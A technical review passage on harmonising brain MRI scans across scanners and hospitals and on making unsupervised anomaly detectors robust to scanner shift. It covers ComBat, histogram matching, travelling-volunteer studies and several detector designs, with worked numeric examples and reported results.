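Histogram matching gives the darkest 10% of a scan's voxels the values of the darkest 10% in a reference scan, and so on up to the brightest. It can shift each tissue's brightness by a different amount, so it can correct grey matter from 0.56 to 0.50 while leaving white matter unchanged. It cannot correct a change in which tissues are darker or brighter than others, such as fluid that is dark on one scan and bright on the other. It also does not use a voxel's position, so uneven brightness and blurred edges remain.

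The method assumes that both brains contain the same proportions of each tissue. Suppose the reference has 10% fluid, 45% grey matter and 45% white matter, and an older patient, scanned on the same machine, has 20%, 40% and 40%. Exact matching keeps only half of the patient's fluid dark. It brightens the other half to the level of grey matter, and an eighth of the grey matter to the level of white matter. The patient's wide ventricles partly disappear, and some healthy grey matter looks abnormal. Practical versions match only selected percentiles, which reduces the effect.

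Histogram matching can also hide a bright lesion. If the lesion makes up the brightest 5% of a scan, matching gives it the intensities of the brightest 5% of a healthy brain.

### ComBat, a statistical correction for measurements

ComBat estimates how each site shifts and stretches a measurement, then reverses both. Researchers first built it to combine gene-expression data from different laboratory batches. In brain imaging it usually corrects measurements such as the thickness of the cortex or the volume of a structure. For measurement v of person j at site i, the model is

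y_ijv = α_v + x_ijᵀβ_v + γ_iv + δ_iv · e_ijv

- α_v is the overall mean of the measurement.
- x_ij lists the person's covariates, such as age and sex, and β_v is the effect of each on the measurement.
- γ_iv is the site offset, the amount that the site adds to everyone's value.
- δ_iv is the site scale, which is above 1 if values at the site are more spread out than elsewhere.
- e_ijv is what remains, which includes individual variation and any disease that the covariates don't cover.

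The corrected value subtracts the offset, divides the remainder by the scale and keeps the mean and the covariate effects:

corrected y = (y − α_v − xᵀβ_v − γ_iv) / δ_iv + α_v + xᵀβ_v

Suppose a patient's ventricles measure 36 ml, the mean and her covariates predict 28 ml, and her site has an offset of 2 ml and a scale of 1.5. The corrected volume is (36 − 28 − 2) / 1.5 + 28, or 32 ml.

Estimates of a site's offset and scale are unreliable when the site has few patients. ComBat therefore assumes that a site's offsets for different measurements come from a common distribution, and makes the same assumption about its scales. It then pulls each estimate towards the typical value for that site, which makes the method usable with small samples. ComBat doesn't correct scanner effects that differ from one patient to another, or differences between sites in how measurements vary together. An extension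 called CovBat tries to correct the latter.

### Two hospitals with ventricles of 20 and 30 ml

Suppose ventricular volume averages 20 ml at hospital A, where the detector was trained, and 30 ml at hospital B. The simplest correction subtracts 10 ml from every patient's volume at B. Whether this is right depends on what causes the difference, which we can't tell from the two averages.

| Cause of the 10 ml difference | Correct adjustment at B | Result of subtracting 10 ml |
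|---|---|---|
| Scanner and software | −10 ml | Correct |
| B's patients are older | none | A 70-year-old's normal 30 ml becomes 20 ml, and a 40-year-old's normal 20 ml becomes 10 ml |
| More of B's patients have shrinking brains | none | The average patient at B looks as healthy as the average patient at A |
| 2 ml scanner, 8 ml age | −2 ml | Every patient at B ends up 8 ml too low |

Behrendt and colleagues use enlarged ventricles as an example of a contextual anomaly, one that is abnormal in some people and normal in others. Subtracting the hospital average removes part of that context. This may reduce alarms among hospital B's older patients, but it hides early disease in the younger ones.

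Including age as a covariate helps if both hospitals treat people of similar ages. If 70-year-olds have ventricles of the same size at A and B, the model attributes the difference between the hospitals to age and sets the site offset near zero. If A has only 40-year-olds and B only 70-year-olds, a scanner effect of 10 ml, an age effect of 10 ml and any mixture of the two fit the data equally well. Hu and colleagues warn that estimates become unstable when traits such as age are heavily imbalanced between sites, and that harmonisation can then make the data worse.

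Standard ComBat assumes that measurements change with age along a straight line. Ventricle growth speeds up with age, so part of the curve can end up in the site offset even when the sites' age ranges overlap. ComBat-GAM, another extension, fits a curve instead.

Disease is harder to include as a covariate because the detector is meant to find it, so its value is unknown for new patients. The offset and scale should therefore be estimated from healthy people at each hospital and applied to everyone scanned there. TL-ComBat, a version of ComBat, can apply estimates from existing data to new patients from a known site. Like resetting the threshold, this approach requires healthy scans from each hospital.

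A common check of harmonisation can miss the removal of real differences between patients. Researchers train a classifier to guess the site from the corrected data, and they consider the harmonisation successful if the classifier fails. But if hospital B's patients really are older, a perfect correction would preserve their larger ventricles, and the classifier could still use these to guess the site. A method that wrongly removed the effect of age would do better on this check.

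### What travelling volunteers can settle

Scanning the same people at both hospitals within a short time separates the scanner's effect from the patients'. If volunteers' ventricles average 22 ml on A's scanner and 24 ml on B's, the scanner accounts for 2 ml of the 10 ml difference. The other 8 ml must come from differences between the hospitals' patients and should stay in the data.

Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, sent nine healthy men to 12 sites in Japan for 411 sessions of functional MRI, which tracks brain activity. They combined these scans with scans of patients and healthy people from the same network of sites, and analysed how strongly activity was correlated between pairs of brain regions.

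The table shows the standard deviation of each effect across 35,778 such pairs, so larger numbers mean a stronger influence.

| Source of variation | Size of effect |
|---|---|
| Differences between the individual volunteers | 0.066 |
| Scanner and protocol | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Which healthy people a site recruited | 0.027 |

The scanner had a larger effect than any of the three disorders, but differences in whom each site recruited had almost as large an effect as autism. A method that removes the whole difference between sites therefore removes a good deal of real biology. A model in which each site recruits from its own subpopulation also fitted the data better than one in which all sites sample the same population, so collecting more patients at the same hospitals would not remove these differences.

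Yamashita's team used a method designed to isolate the scanner effect and subtract nothing else, but it reduced that effect by only 29%.

A study of brain structure, which is closer to what anomaly detectors examine, had better results. In *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder elucidated using traveling-subject harmonization*, 14 volunteers visited four scanners. Before correction, measurements of 40 of 82 brain regions differed significantly between scanners in the same people, and after correction none did. Agreement between scans of the same person, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.60 to 0.68 with either a correction based on the volunteers or ComBat. Agreement was still below 1, so the lack of significant differences doesn't mean the scanners had become interchangeable.

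*Validation of cross-sectional and longitudinal ComBat harmonization methods* also used travelling volunteers. It reports median false positive rates of around 5%, which measure how often a statistical test found a difference between two randomly formed groups, not the share of healthy scans or voxels that a detector flags.

People who can travel between hospitals tend to be younger and healthier than patients. Yamashita and colleagues recruited only men aged 24 to 32, whose scans cannot show how a scanner renders an 80-year-old's ventricles or a lesion. Each person's scans also have to be close together in time, or ageing and disease will look like scanner effects, and people have to make new visits whenever a scanner is added.

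### From measurements to whole images

A reconstruction-based detector takes an image as input rather than a list of volumes. Developers can align the brains and then apply ComBat to each voxel position separately, but Hu and colleagues consider this method "almost certainly inadequate" for this purpose.

One likely reason is that the same position holds different tissue in different people, especially in the folded cortex. Suppose a new scanner makes grey matter 0.06 brighter and leaves fluid unchanged. At a position where half the people have grey matter and half have fluid, the average offset is 0.03. Subtracting it leaves the grey matter 0.03 too bright and makes the fluid 0.03 too dark.

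Kushol and colleagues tried ComBat on whole images, treating each manufacturer as a site and including age and sex as covariates. They abandoned ComBat-GAM because it produced severe artefacts and blurring. Standard ComBat produced images that looked much like the originals but lost some fine detail in the cortex. The team then tested how well classifiers recognised four conditions on scans from other manufacturers. Accuracy rose in only 13 of 60 comparisons. In one of the worst cases, for Alzheimer's disease, it fell from 83% to 69%.

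*Spatially-informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction* (2026) adapts ComBat to whole 3D images. To test whether this removes scanner effects, it compares the average images from 58 scanners and counts greater similarity as success. But the average images should differ if the scanners serve different populations, so greater similarity could also mean that the method removed real differences between those populations.

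When image harmonisation fails, a hospital could apply the ComBat formula to anomaly scores instead. Without covariates, the formula shifts and rescales each hospital's scores, so it is nearly the same as resetting the threshold and has the same limits.

### Learned harmonisation: Harmonizing Flows

Neural networks can learn corrections that differ by tissue and location. Some train on paired scans of volunteers who travelled between scanners, but such pairs are scarce. CycleGANs don't need pairs. They translate images from one scanner's style to another's and back, and are trained to recover the original. This requirement still leaves the network enough freedom to invent or remove anatomy. Beizaee notes that the risk is greatest when one set of images is healthy and the other is not. This is the usual situation in anomaly detection, and a network that makes patients' scans resemble healthy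 ones may erase the lesion before the detector receives the image.

Harmonizing Flows, which Beizaee developed with colleagues, needs only scans from the reference hospital for training. It has three steps.

First, a normalising flow learns what reference scans look like. A flow is a network of reversible transformations g that turns simple random numbers u into images x. Running it backwards gives the probability density of any image:

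log p(x) = log p(u) + log |det J|, where u = g⁻¹(x)

The first term measures how probable the numbers u are under a normal distribution. In the second term, J describes how strongly the reverse transformation stretches or compresses the space around the image, as the slope did in the earlier example of squared brightness values. Training raises the probability of reference scans and lowers that of copies with strongly altered brightness or contrast. This pushes the flow to learn how the scanner makes images look rather than the age or sex of the people scanned.

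Second, a separate network, the harmoniser, learns to restore reference scans from randomly altered copies. It can then roughly correct brightness and contrast, even in scans from scanners it wasn't trained on.

Third, at the new hospital, the developers freeze the flow and feed it the harmoniser's output. They adjust the harmoniser so that the flow assigns the new scans a higher probability, and stop when that probability reaches the level typical of reference scans.

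The main test used T1-weighted scans of healthy people from seven sites. Beizaee and colleagues trained a network to outline brain structures on scans from one site, applied it to scans from the other six, and repeated this for every site. The table shows the average Dice scores.

| Preparation of the new scans | Dice score |
|---|---|
| No harmonisation | 0.36 |
| Histogram matching | 0.64 |
| ComBat | 0.73 |
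| CycleGAN | 0.75 |
| Harmonizing Flows | 0.83 |

Histogram matching and Harmonizing Flows both reproduced the reference histogram almost perfectly, but histogram matching scored much lower, so a matching histogram is evidently not enough. The second step of Harmonizing Flows added about 0.44 to the score, while the flow added only about 0.02. Varying the outlining network's training images instead worked almost as well as Harmonizing Flows, with a score of 0.82.

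The starting score of 0.36 is unusually low. The team deliberately trained the outlining network without varying the contrast, to make it sensitive to scanner differences, and they describe no brightness scaling like WhiteStripe. Part of each gain may therefore come from basic brightness correction, which would also help explain why ComBat did well here but not for Kushol and colleagues, who had already scaled the brightness of their images.

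A method that improves segmentation can still damage other information in the scans. On T1-weighted scans of newborns, ComBat raised the Dice score from 0.35 to 0.83 but increased the average error in estimating the babies' age from 1.15 to 1.33 weeks. Harmonizing Flows, by contrast, reduced this error to 1.01 weeks.

The method works on single slices, needs scans of similar resolution and takes extra time to adapt. For anomaly detection, the main uncertainty is how it affects lesions. Beizaee checked this by eye in one newborn with brain shrinkage and large ventricles, and the damaged structures remained visible. That is encouraging, but a faint lesion would be much easier to erase than large ventricles.

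### Whether harmonisation reduces false alarms

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured anomaly detection on the same scans before and after harmonisation. The closest test is still the one by Heer and colleagues from 2021, in which healthy slices from another dataset were just as easy to tell apart after histogram matching. Based on their benchmark, Frotscher and colleagues recommend harmonisation that accounts for the scanner, as well as more varied training scans, but they didn't test harmonisation. Beizaee's thesis also presents three anomaly detectors, but its harmonisation experiments cover only outlining and age estimation. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey, cites the same two tasks as evidence that the method works on new scanners.

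Other recent studies use measures of success that provide little information about lesions. *Contrastive Anatomy-Contrast Disentanglement* (2025) tests whether a classifier misidentifies the scanner after images are harmonised and whether harmonisation improves age estimates. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) uses similar measures and adds example images of brain tumours that survive conversion from one MRI contrast to another, but these examples don't establish how often small lesions survive.

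*Efficient and robust 3D blind harmonization for large domain gaps* (2025) compares harmonised scans of travelling volunteers with real scans of the same people on the target machine. Harmonisation raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures similarity, from 18.4 to 22.2 decibels. If the brightest possible value is 1, the typical difference fell from roughly 0.12 to 0.08. Some of the remaining difference comes from noise and imperfect alignment, but it is still close to the threshold of 0.10 in the earlier examples. The method also rebuilds the image from a map of its edges, much as IterMask's first network does, so it might give a lesion the brightness of healthy tissue.

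A direct test of harmonisation would need healthy people and patients scanned on the same machine, one that wasn't used for the training data. Researchers would fix the threshold using scans from the original hospital, run the detector with and without harmonisation, and count the flagged voxels in both groups. Fewer false positives in the healthy people would be an improvement only if the detector still found the patients' lesions.

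## Detectors designed to tolerate harmless differences

Harmonisation makes a new hospital's scans look more like the detector's training scans. Developers can instead leave the new scans unchanged and build a detector that reacts less to harmless differences. They can change the training scans, give the model more information about the scan or the patient, or change how residuals become scores. Any of these changes can also make the detector react less to disease, so a useful test must count both false alarms and missed lesions. Most studies report only the best possible Dice score, which is calculated without scans from healthy people.

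### More scans or more varied scans

A larger training set may not reduce false alarms much. When Frotscher and colleagues retrained their detectors on 3% of the scans, in the experiment mentioned earlier, most false positive rates stayed about the same. So did the average Dice score on the validation scans for every retrained detector except UniAD. The team concluded that the algorithms, not the amount of data, limit current detectors.

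This is good evidence that hundreds of extra volunteers from the same scanners would add little, but it is almost no evidence about new scanners. The full training set came from six scanners. If the team drew the 92 scans in the same proportions, about 18 came from the three IXI scanners and about 74 from the other three, so the smaller set had far fewer people but still covered all six scanners. The healthy test group also came from a scanner in the training set, so scanner shift could not cause false positives there. The comparison changes almost nothing for PatchCore, because its memory bank held only 92 scans even in the main benchmark.

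The variety of the training scans probably matters more than their number. In the invariant-based score of Doorenbos and colleagues, a new scan's noise level adds much less to its score if noise varied among the training scans. When Meissen and colleagues changed only the mix of patients in a chest X-ray training set, keeping the number of images the same, the anomaly scores of healthy people changed. To test this directly for scanners, researchers could train one detector on 92 scans from a single machine and another on 92 scans from six machines, then count the voxels each flags in healthy people scanned on a seventh.

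### Distorting the training scans

Developers who can't get scans from more machines can imitate such scans by distorting the ones they have. Disyre, the detector that learns to remove artificial lesions, does this during training with elastic warping, mirroring and several kinds of brightness change. When Frotscher and colleagues left these distortions out, Disyre's results on the validation scans became clearly worse. Leaving out its processing of scans in small patches slightly improved the results.

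A plausible explanation is that Disyre is trained to remove artificial lesions from distorted scans but leave the distortions in place, so it learns to preserve brightness changes that affect the whole scan and undo local ones. However, Frotscher and colleagues did not add the distortions to the other detectors, and they suspect that the distortions may work only in combination with the artificial lesions. They also measured the effect by Dice score, so it is unclear how much the distortions contribute to Disyre's low false positive rate in healthy people.

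That low rate may come with reduced sensitivity. With the threshold fixed in advance, Disyre had the best Dice score for tumours on T2-weighted scans (0.65), but on T1-weighted scans it scored only 0.26, against 0.44 for FAE. Disyre flags very little healthy tissue, so the low score on T1 scans probably reflects missed tumour. It also scored only 0.14 for multiple sclerosis and 0.11 for white matter hyperintensities on T1 scans, although the other detectors did worse.

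Training with elastic warping that widens the ventricles teaches the model to accept wide ventricles. This should reduce false alarms in older people, but it could also make the model miss brain shrinkage caused by Alzheimer's disease.

### Training on artificial lesions

Artificial lesions give the model examples of what to remove, so it doesn't have to treat every unfamiliar feature as disease, but the developers have to guess what disease looks like.

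Myles and colleagues studied a case in which the guess is incomplete. They built a detector for swelling in handwritten digits, then tested it on swollen digits and on digits with small fractures. Its score combines the size of the swelling it infers, the distortion of the image, and how unusual the digit still looks after the detector undoes the swelling. Removing the last of these three parts from the score lowered the AUROC for fractured digits from 0.92 to 0.61 but hardly changed detection of swollen digits.

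The detector thus catches anomalies that its developers didn't anticipate mainly by measuring how unusual the repaired image looks. A scan from an unfamiliar machine would also look unusual after repair, so removing this measure from the score would make a detector less vulnerable to scanner shift but also less able to catch unexpected diseases.

Myles and colleagues trained a brain MRI model on healthy CamCAN scans and tested it on strokes and tumours from other collections. Its best possible Dice score on the stroke scans was 0.38, compared with a published 0.45 for Disyre. The model also estimates where the anomaly is, but the estimated centre was within four pixels of the lesion in only 29% of the stroke slices, compared with 72% of slices from T2-weighted tumour scans.

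A change of disease can reverse the ranking of detectors. *Unsupervised Brain Anomaly Detection as a Bayesian Inverse Problem with Diffusion Prior* (Roy, Dorent and Burgos, 2026) compared a denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove artificial noise, with a variational autoencoder. The denoising model's best Dice score was higher on large tumours in FLAIR scans, where lesions are bright (0.69 against 0.56), but lower on PET scans with simulated Alzheimer's disease, where parts of the brain take up less tracer and look darker (0.47 against 0.62).

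### Guiding the reconstruction with the scan

An ordinary diffusion model loses part of the scan's brightness pattern when it adds noise, and tends to replace it with the pattern of the training scans. The model in *Guided Reconstruction with Conditioned Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* counters this with its 128-number summary of the noise-free scan. From the summary and the current noise level, the model calculates two values, γ and β, for every feature f in the denoising network, and adjusts the feature:

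f′ = f · (γ + 1) + β

If both values are 0, the feature does not change. Each pair of values applies to the whole feature map, so the summary cannot easily convey the exact position of a small lesion. It does convey coarse brightness. When the researchers replaced the model's input with pure noise and kept only the summary, the model still produced a blurry version of the scan.

They trained the model on healthy IXI scans and tested it on four collections not used in training. The ratio in the table is again the error in lesions divided by the error in healthy tissue.

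| Test scans | Best Dice, ordinary | Best Dice, guided | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, T2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Stroke, T1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Multiple sclerosis, T2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| White matter hyperintensities, T1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The gains in Dice score were statistically significant for tumours and stroke. The higher ratios of lesion to healthy residuals suggest that guidance improves the model's reconstruction of healthy tissue more than its reconstruction of lesions. But the ratio can rise even if lesions become fainter in the anomaly map. Suppose guidance reduces the healthy residual from 0.010 to 0.007 and the lesion residual from 0.060 to 0.049. The ratio rises from 6 to 7, but the lesion residual falls below a detection threshold of 0.05. The hospital would have to lower the threshold to detect the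 lesion, which would undo some of the reduction in false alarms.

The study also compares the brightness histograms of scans and reconstructions. On healthy scans with altered contrast, guidance reduced the reported difference by a factor of up to 17. But the paper's formula subtracts one histogram's entropy from the other's. Histograms with the same shape have the same entropy even if one image is much brighter, so the measure can miss the uniform brightness difference that causes false alarms.

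### How much of the scan the model may copy

In *Deep Generative Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Behrendt (2026) argues that the trade-off between copying lesions and making errors in healthy tissue comes from how strongly developers restrict the model.

*Mitigating the Reconstruction-Detection Trade-Off in VAE-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Senellart, Solal and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on PET scans by varying the weight of the term that keeps a variational autoencoder's codes close to a standard normal distribution. Choosing the model with the smallest error on healthy scans would have selected the worst detector. Raising the weight from 1 to 50 increased the average squared error on healthy brains from 0.00114 to 0.00126, but it also raised the average precision for simulated Alzheimer's disease from 0.48 to 0.56.

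A "sparse" version, which discourages the decoder from relying on numbers in the code that it does not need, reached the same precision of 0.56 with a smaller healthy error of 0.00120. The advantage disappeared on real patients, where every model had an AUROC of about 0.81 when the team used each person's average anomaly score to distinguish 50 people with Alzheimer's disease from 50 healthy people.

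Roy and colleagues let the model decide where it may depart from the scan. For each pixel it estimates a mask value m between 0 and 1 along with the reconstruction, and it pays a penalty for differences:

penalty = m² · (x − x̂)² / (2r²) − ln m

The first term penalizes differences between the reconstruction and the scan. A low m reduces that penalty, but the second term penalizes a low m. Leaving aside the terms that keep the mask smooth, the m that minimizes the total penalty is 1 as long as the difference is smaller than r. Beyond that, it equals r divided by the difference, so a difference of twice r gives an m of 0.5. The mask serves as the anomaly map, with low values marking disease.

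The team trained this model on healthy FLAIR scans from ADNI and tested it on BraTS, where it reached a best Dice score of 0.72 on large tumours. Without the mask, the model had to match the scan everywhere, so it reconstructed the tumours and the score fell to 0.00.

The mask prevents copying, but it doesn't identify the cause of a difference. The researchers calibrated r on healthy validation scans. If a new scanner produces larger differences in healthy tissue that the model cannot reproduce, m will fall there too. They did not report false positive rates in healthy people, so the size of this effect is unknown.

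### Giving the model age and sex

Age and sex are safer inputs than image features in one respect, because they contain no picture of the lesion for the model to copy. A model given an age of 75 as input can reconstruct ventricles of a size typical for that age instead of the narrower ones it learned mostly from young people.

Giving the model the patient's age can also improve detection. Suppose ventricles of 30 ml are normal at 70 but large at 40, when 20 ml is typical. Without age as an input, a model may treat 30 ml as normal in both patients. With it, the model can reconstruct the younger patient's ventricles at 20 ml and flag the extra 10 ml.

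Frotscher and colleagues recommend including demographic traits in detectors but did not test the idea. The closest evidence in this literature comes from normative models. Rutherford and colleagues found that adding race as an input to these models removed most of the differences between groups in individual brain regions. However, each normative model predicts a single measurement, while a reconstruction-based detector must produce an image of a whole brain that is appropriate for the patient's age.

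The approach still depends on having enough healthy older people in the training set. If some of them have undiagnosed disease, the model learns that early shrinkage is normal at 75 and stops flagging it. Giving the model age and sex also does not help it handle an unfamiliar scanner.

### Weighing residuals by normal variation

Some healthy structures, such as the folds of the cortex, vary so much between people that no model can predict them exactly. Hadzic, Urschler and Bercea (2026), in *VariaFlow*, therefore measure how much the reconstruction itself varies. Their model hides small windows of the scan and fills them in from the surrounding tissue. It does this five times with different random noise, takes the median reconstruction to calculate the residual R, and divides R by the spread of the five versions:

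S = R / (σ + 0.025)

Here σ is the standard deviation at each pixel, and 0.025 prevents the score from becoming huge where σ is close to zero. In these invented examples, every residual is 0.10:

| Place in the scan | σ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy ventricle edge | 0.075 | 1.0 |
| Lesion in white matter | 0.015 | 2.5 |
| White matter with unfamiliar brightness | 0.015 | 2.5 |
| Lesion in the folded cortex | 0.075 | 1.0 |

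Weighting suppresses the false alarm at the ventricle edge, where the five reconstructions disagree. If all five replace an unfamiliar brightness with the same familiar value, the resulting false alarm remains. Weighting also lowers the score of a lesion in a part of the brain that varies a lot. Hadzic and colleagues show an example in which their detector missed a lesion that looked like normal cortical folding and flagged an imaging artefact.

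Filling in small windows probably helps more with scanner differences than weighting does, because the visible tissue around each window shows the model how bright that scanner makes the brain. However, the tests do not separate the two effects. Weighting raised the AUPRC from 0.40 to 0.53 on stroke scans from a familiar collection, but the team did not repeat this comparison on unfamiliar scans.

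All detectors were trained on healthy T1-weighted slices from IXI and the stroke collection ATLAS, then tested on ATLAS and two tumour collections not used in training. REFLECT, the strongest competitor, learns to remove artificial anomalies from a compressed version of the scan.

| Detector | AUPRC, stroke (ATLAS) | AUPRC, tumours (UCSF) | AUPRC, tumours (BraTS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IterMask | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
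| REFLECT | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| VariaFlow | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

VariaFlow lost much less than the other two, but both the disease and the source of the scans changed, so the table can't show how much of any loss was due to the scanner. At a threshold that catches half the tumour pixels in BraTS, 61% of the pixels VariaFlow flags are healthy, compared with 75% for REFLECT.

At the threshold with the best Dice score, VariaFlow missed 41% of the stroke pixels and 47% of the BraTS tumour pixels. For small lesions, it had the best Dice score on all three collections, including 0.19 on ATLAS, twice REFLECT's. But it barely outlined small lesions on the unfamiliar collections, scoring only 0.03 on BraTS. All test slices contained lesions, so the study did not measure a false positive rate for healthy people.

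Senellart and colleagues instead take the residual at each voxel, subtract the average residual of healthy people, and divide by the healthy standard deviation. If a hospital calculated the average and standard deviation from its own healthy scans, this would also remove a constant scanner difference. For example, if white matter is 0.14 too dark in every healthy person, the average residual there is −0.14, and subtracting it leaves 0. The team's healthy scans and patient scans came from the same study, so the team did not test this.

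### Separating scanner style from anatomy

*Unsupervised anomaly detection in brain MRI via disentangled anatomy learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that splits a scan into an image of the anatomy and a description of the scanner's style, meaning how it rendered that anatomy. The model reduces the anatomical image to its edges, reconstructs healthy anatomy from them and then adds the style back. Restoring that scan's style should avoid the widespread false positives of IterMask, which also works from edges but has to infer the brightness.

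Yang and colleagues tested the method on scans of 4,443 patients from nine public datasets. They report that it beat existing methods by 18 percentage points in average precision and 14 in Dice score. Neither measure counts false alarms in healthy people. Like guided diffusion, the model could treat a disease that affects all the white matter as scanner style.

Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, apply the same idea to detectors that compare features. During training they add a penalty for every pair of hospitals whose normal images have different features:

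penalty = Σ MMD(features at hospital i, features at hospital j)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions and is zero if they are identical. One team tested six detectors on microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, training on images from two or three and testing on the rest. An MMD penalty raised the AUROC for detecting tumours at the unseen hospitals by 2% to 8%.

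A moderate penalty worked best. If the penalty is too strong, the network can minimize it by giving every image the same features, which makes healthy and diseased tissue indistinguishable. Even a moderate penalty can remove real differences if the hospitals treat different patients. For example, if the brain scans came from a children's hospital and a memory clinic, the penalty would push the network to ignore ventricle size.

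### Refusing unfamiliar scans

A hospital can also check whether a scan resembles the training data before running the detector, and send unfamiliar scans to a radiologist instead. But disease makes scans look unfamiliar too, as Heer and colleagues found with the WAIC score. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, their AUROCs imply that a limit that rejects 5% of familiar healthy slices would reject about 41% of unfamiliar healthy slices and 90% of slices with a tumour.

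Checking the scanner model and settings recorded in the image file avoids this problem, because those entries do not depend on the patient's disease. But this check cannot identify patients whose anatomy is rare in the training set, and it excludes everyone scanned on an unlisted machine.

Suppose 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have scans from an unfamiliar machine, and 2% of the patients scanned on each machine are ill. The detector wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans from the familiar machines and 26% of those from the unfamiliar one. It raises about 90 false alarms if it is used on everyone. Excluding the 200 unfamiliar scans reduces this to about 39, but the detector then doesn't check the scans of 4 ill patients.

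At ten minutes per scan, a radiologist would need 33 hours to read the 200 refused scans, but less than 9 hours to check the 51 false alarms that the refusals avoided. Referral therefore saves no time unless a radiologist was going to read every scan anyway. If nobody reads the refused scans promptly, patients at hospitals with older or less common scanners go unserved. With an image-based check, so do patients with implants, patients who cannot lie still and patients with large lesions.

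### What a new hospital has to supply

Most of these methods can run at a new hospital without extra data, so they are easier to introduce than harmonisation or a recalibrated threshold.

| Method | Needed at the new hospital | Main measures in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted training scans and artificial lesions (Disyre) | Only the patient's scan | Dice score and per-voxel false positive rate in healthy people, both at a fixed threshold |
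| Guided diffusion | Only the patient's scan | Best Dice score and AUPRC |
| Age and sex as inputs | The patient's age and sex | Not tested by Frotscher and colleagues |
| Anomaly mask (Roy and colleagues) | Only the patient's scan | Best Dice score and average precision |
| VariaFlow | Only the patient's scan, and about 18 seconds of computing per slice | Best Dice score and AUPRC |
| Residuals scaled by local healthy scans | Healthy scans from that scanner | Not tested at a new hospital |
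| Separate scanner style (Yang and colleagues) | Only the patient's scan | Dice score and average precision |
| Features that match across hospitals (Carvalho and colleagues) | Only the patient's image, but developers must know the hospital of each training image | AUROC |
| Refusal by scanner record | Scanner details, and someone to read the refused scans | No test of false alarms or missed disease |

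A detector may run without local data, but using it safely still requires healthy scans from the hospital's own machines to measure how many false alarms it raises there. Disyre is the only method in the table with published false-alarm counts for healthy people on unfamiliar scanners, and its rate, though low, was higher on those scanners than on the familiar one.
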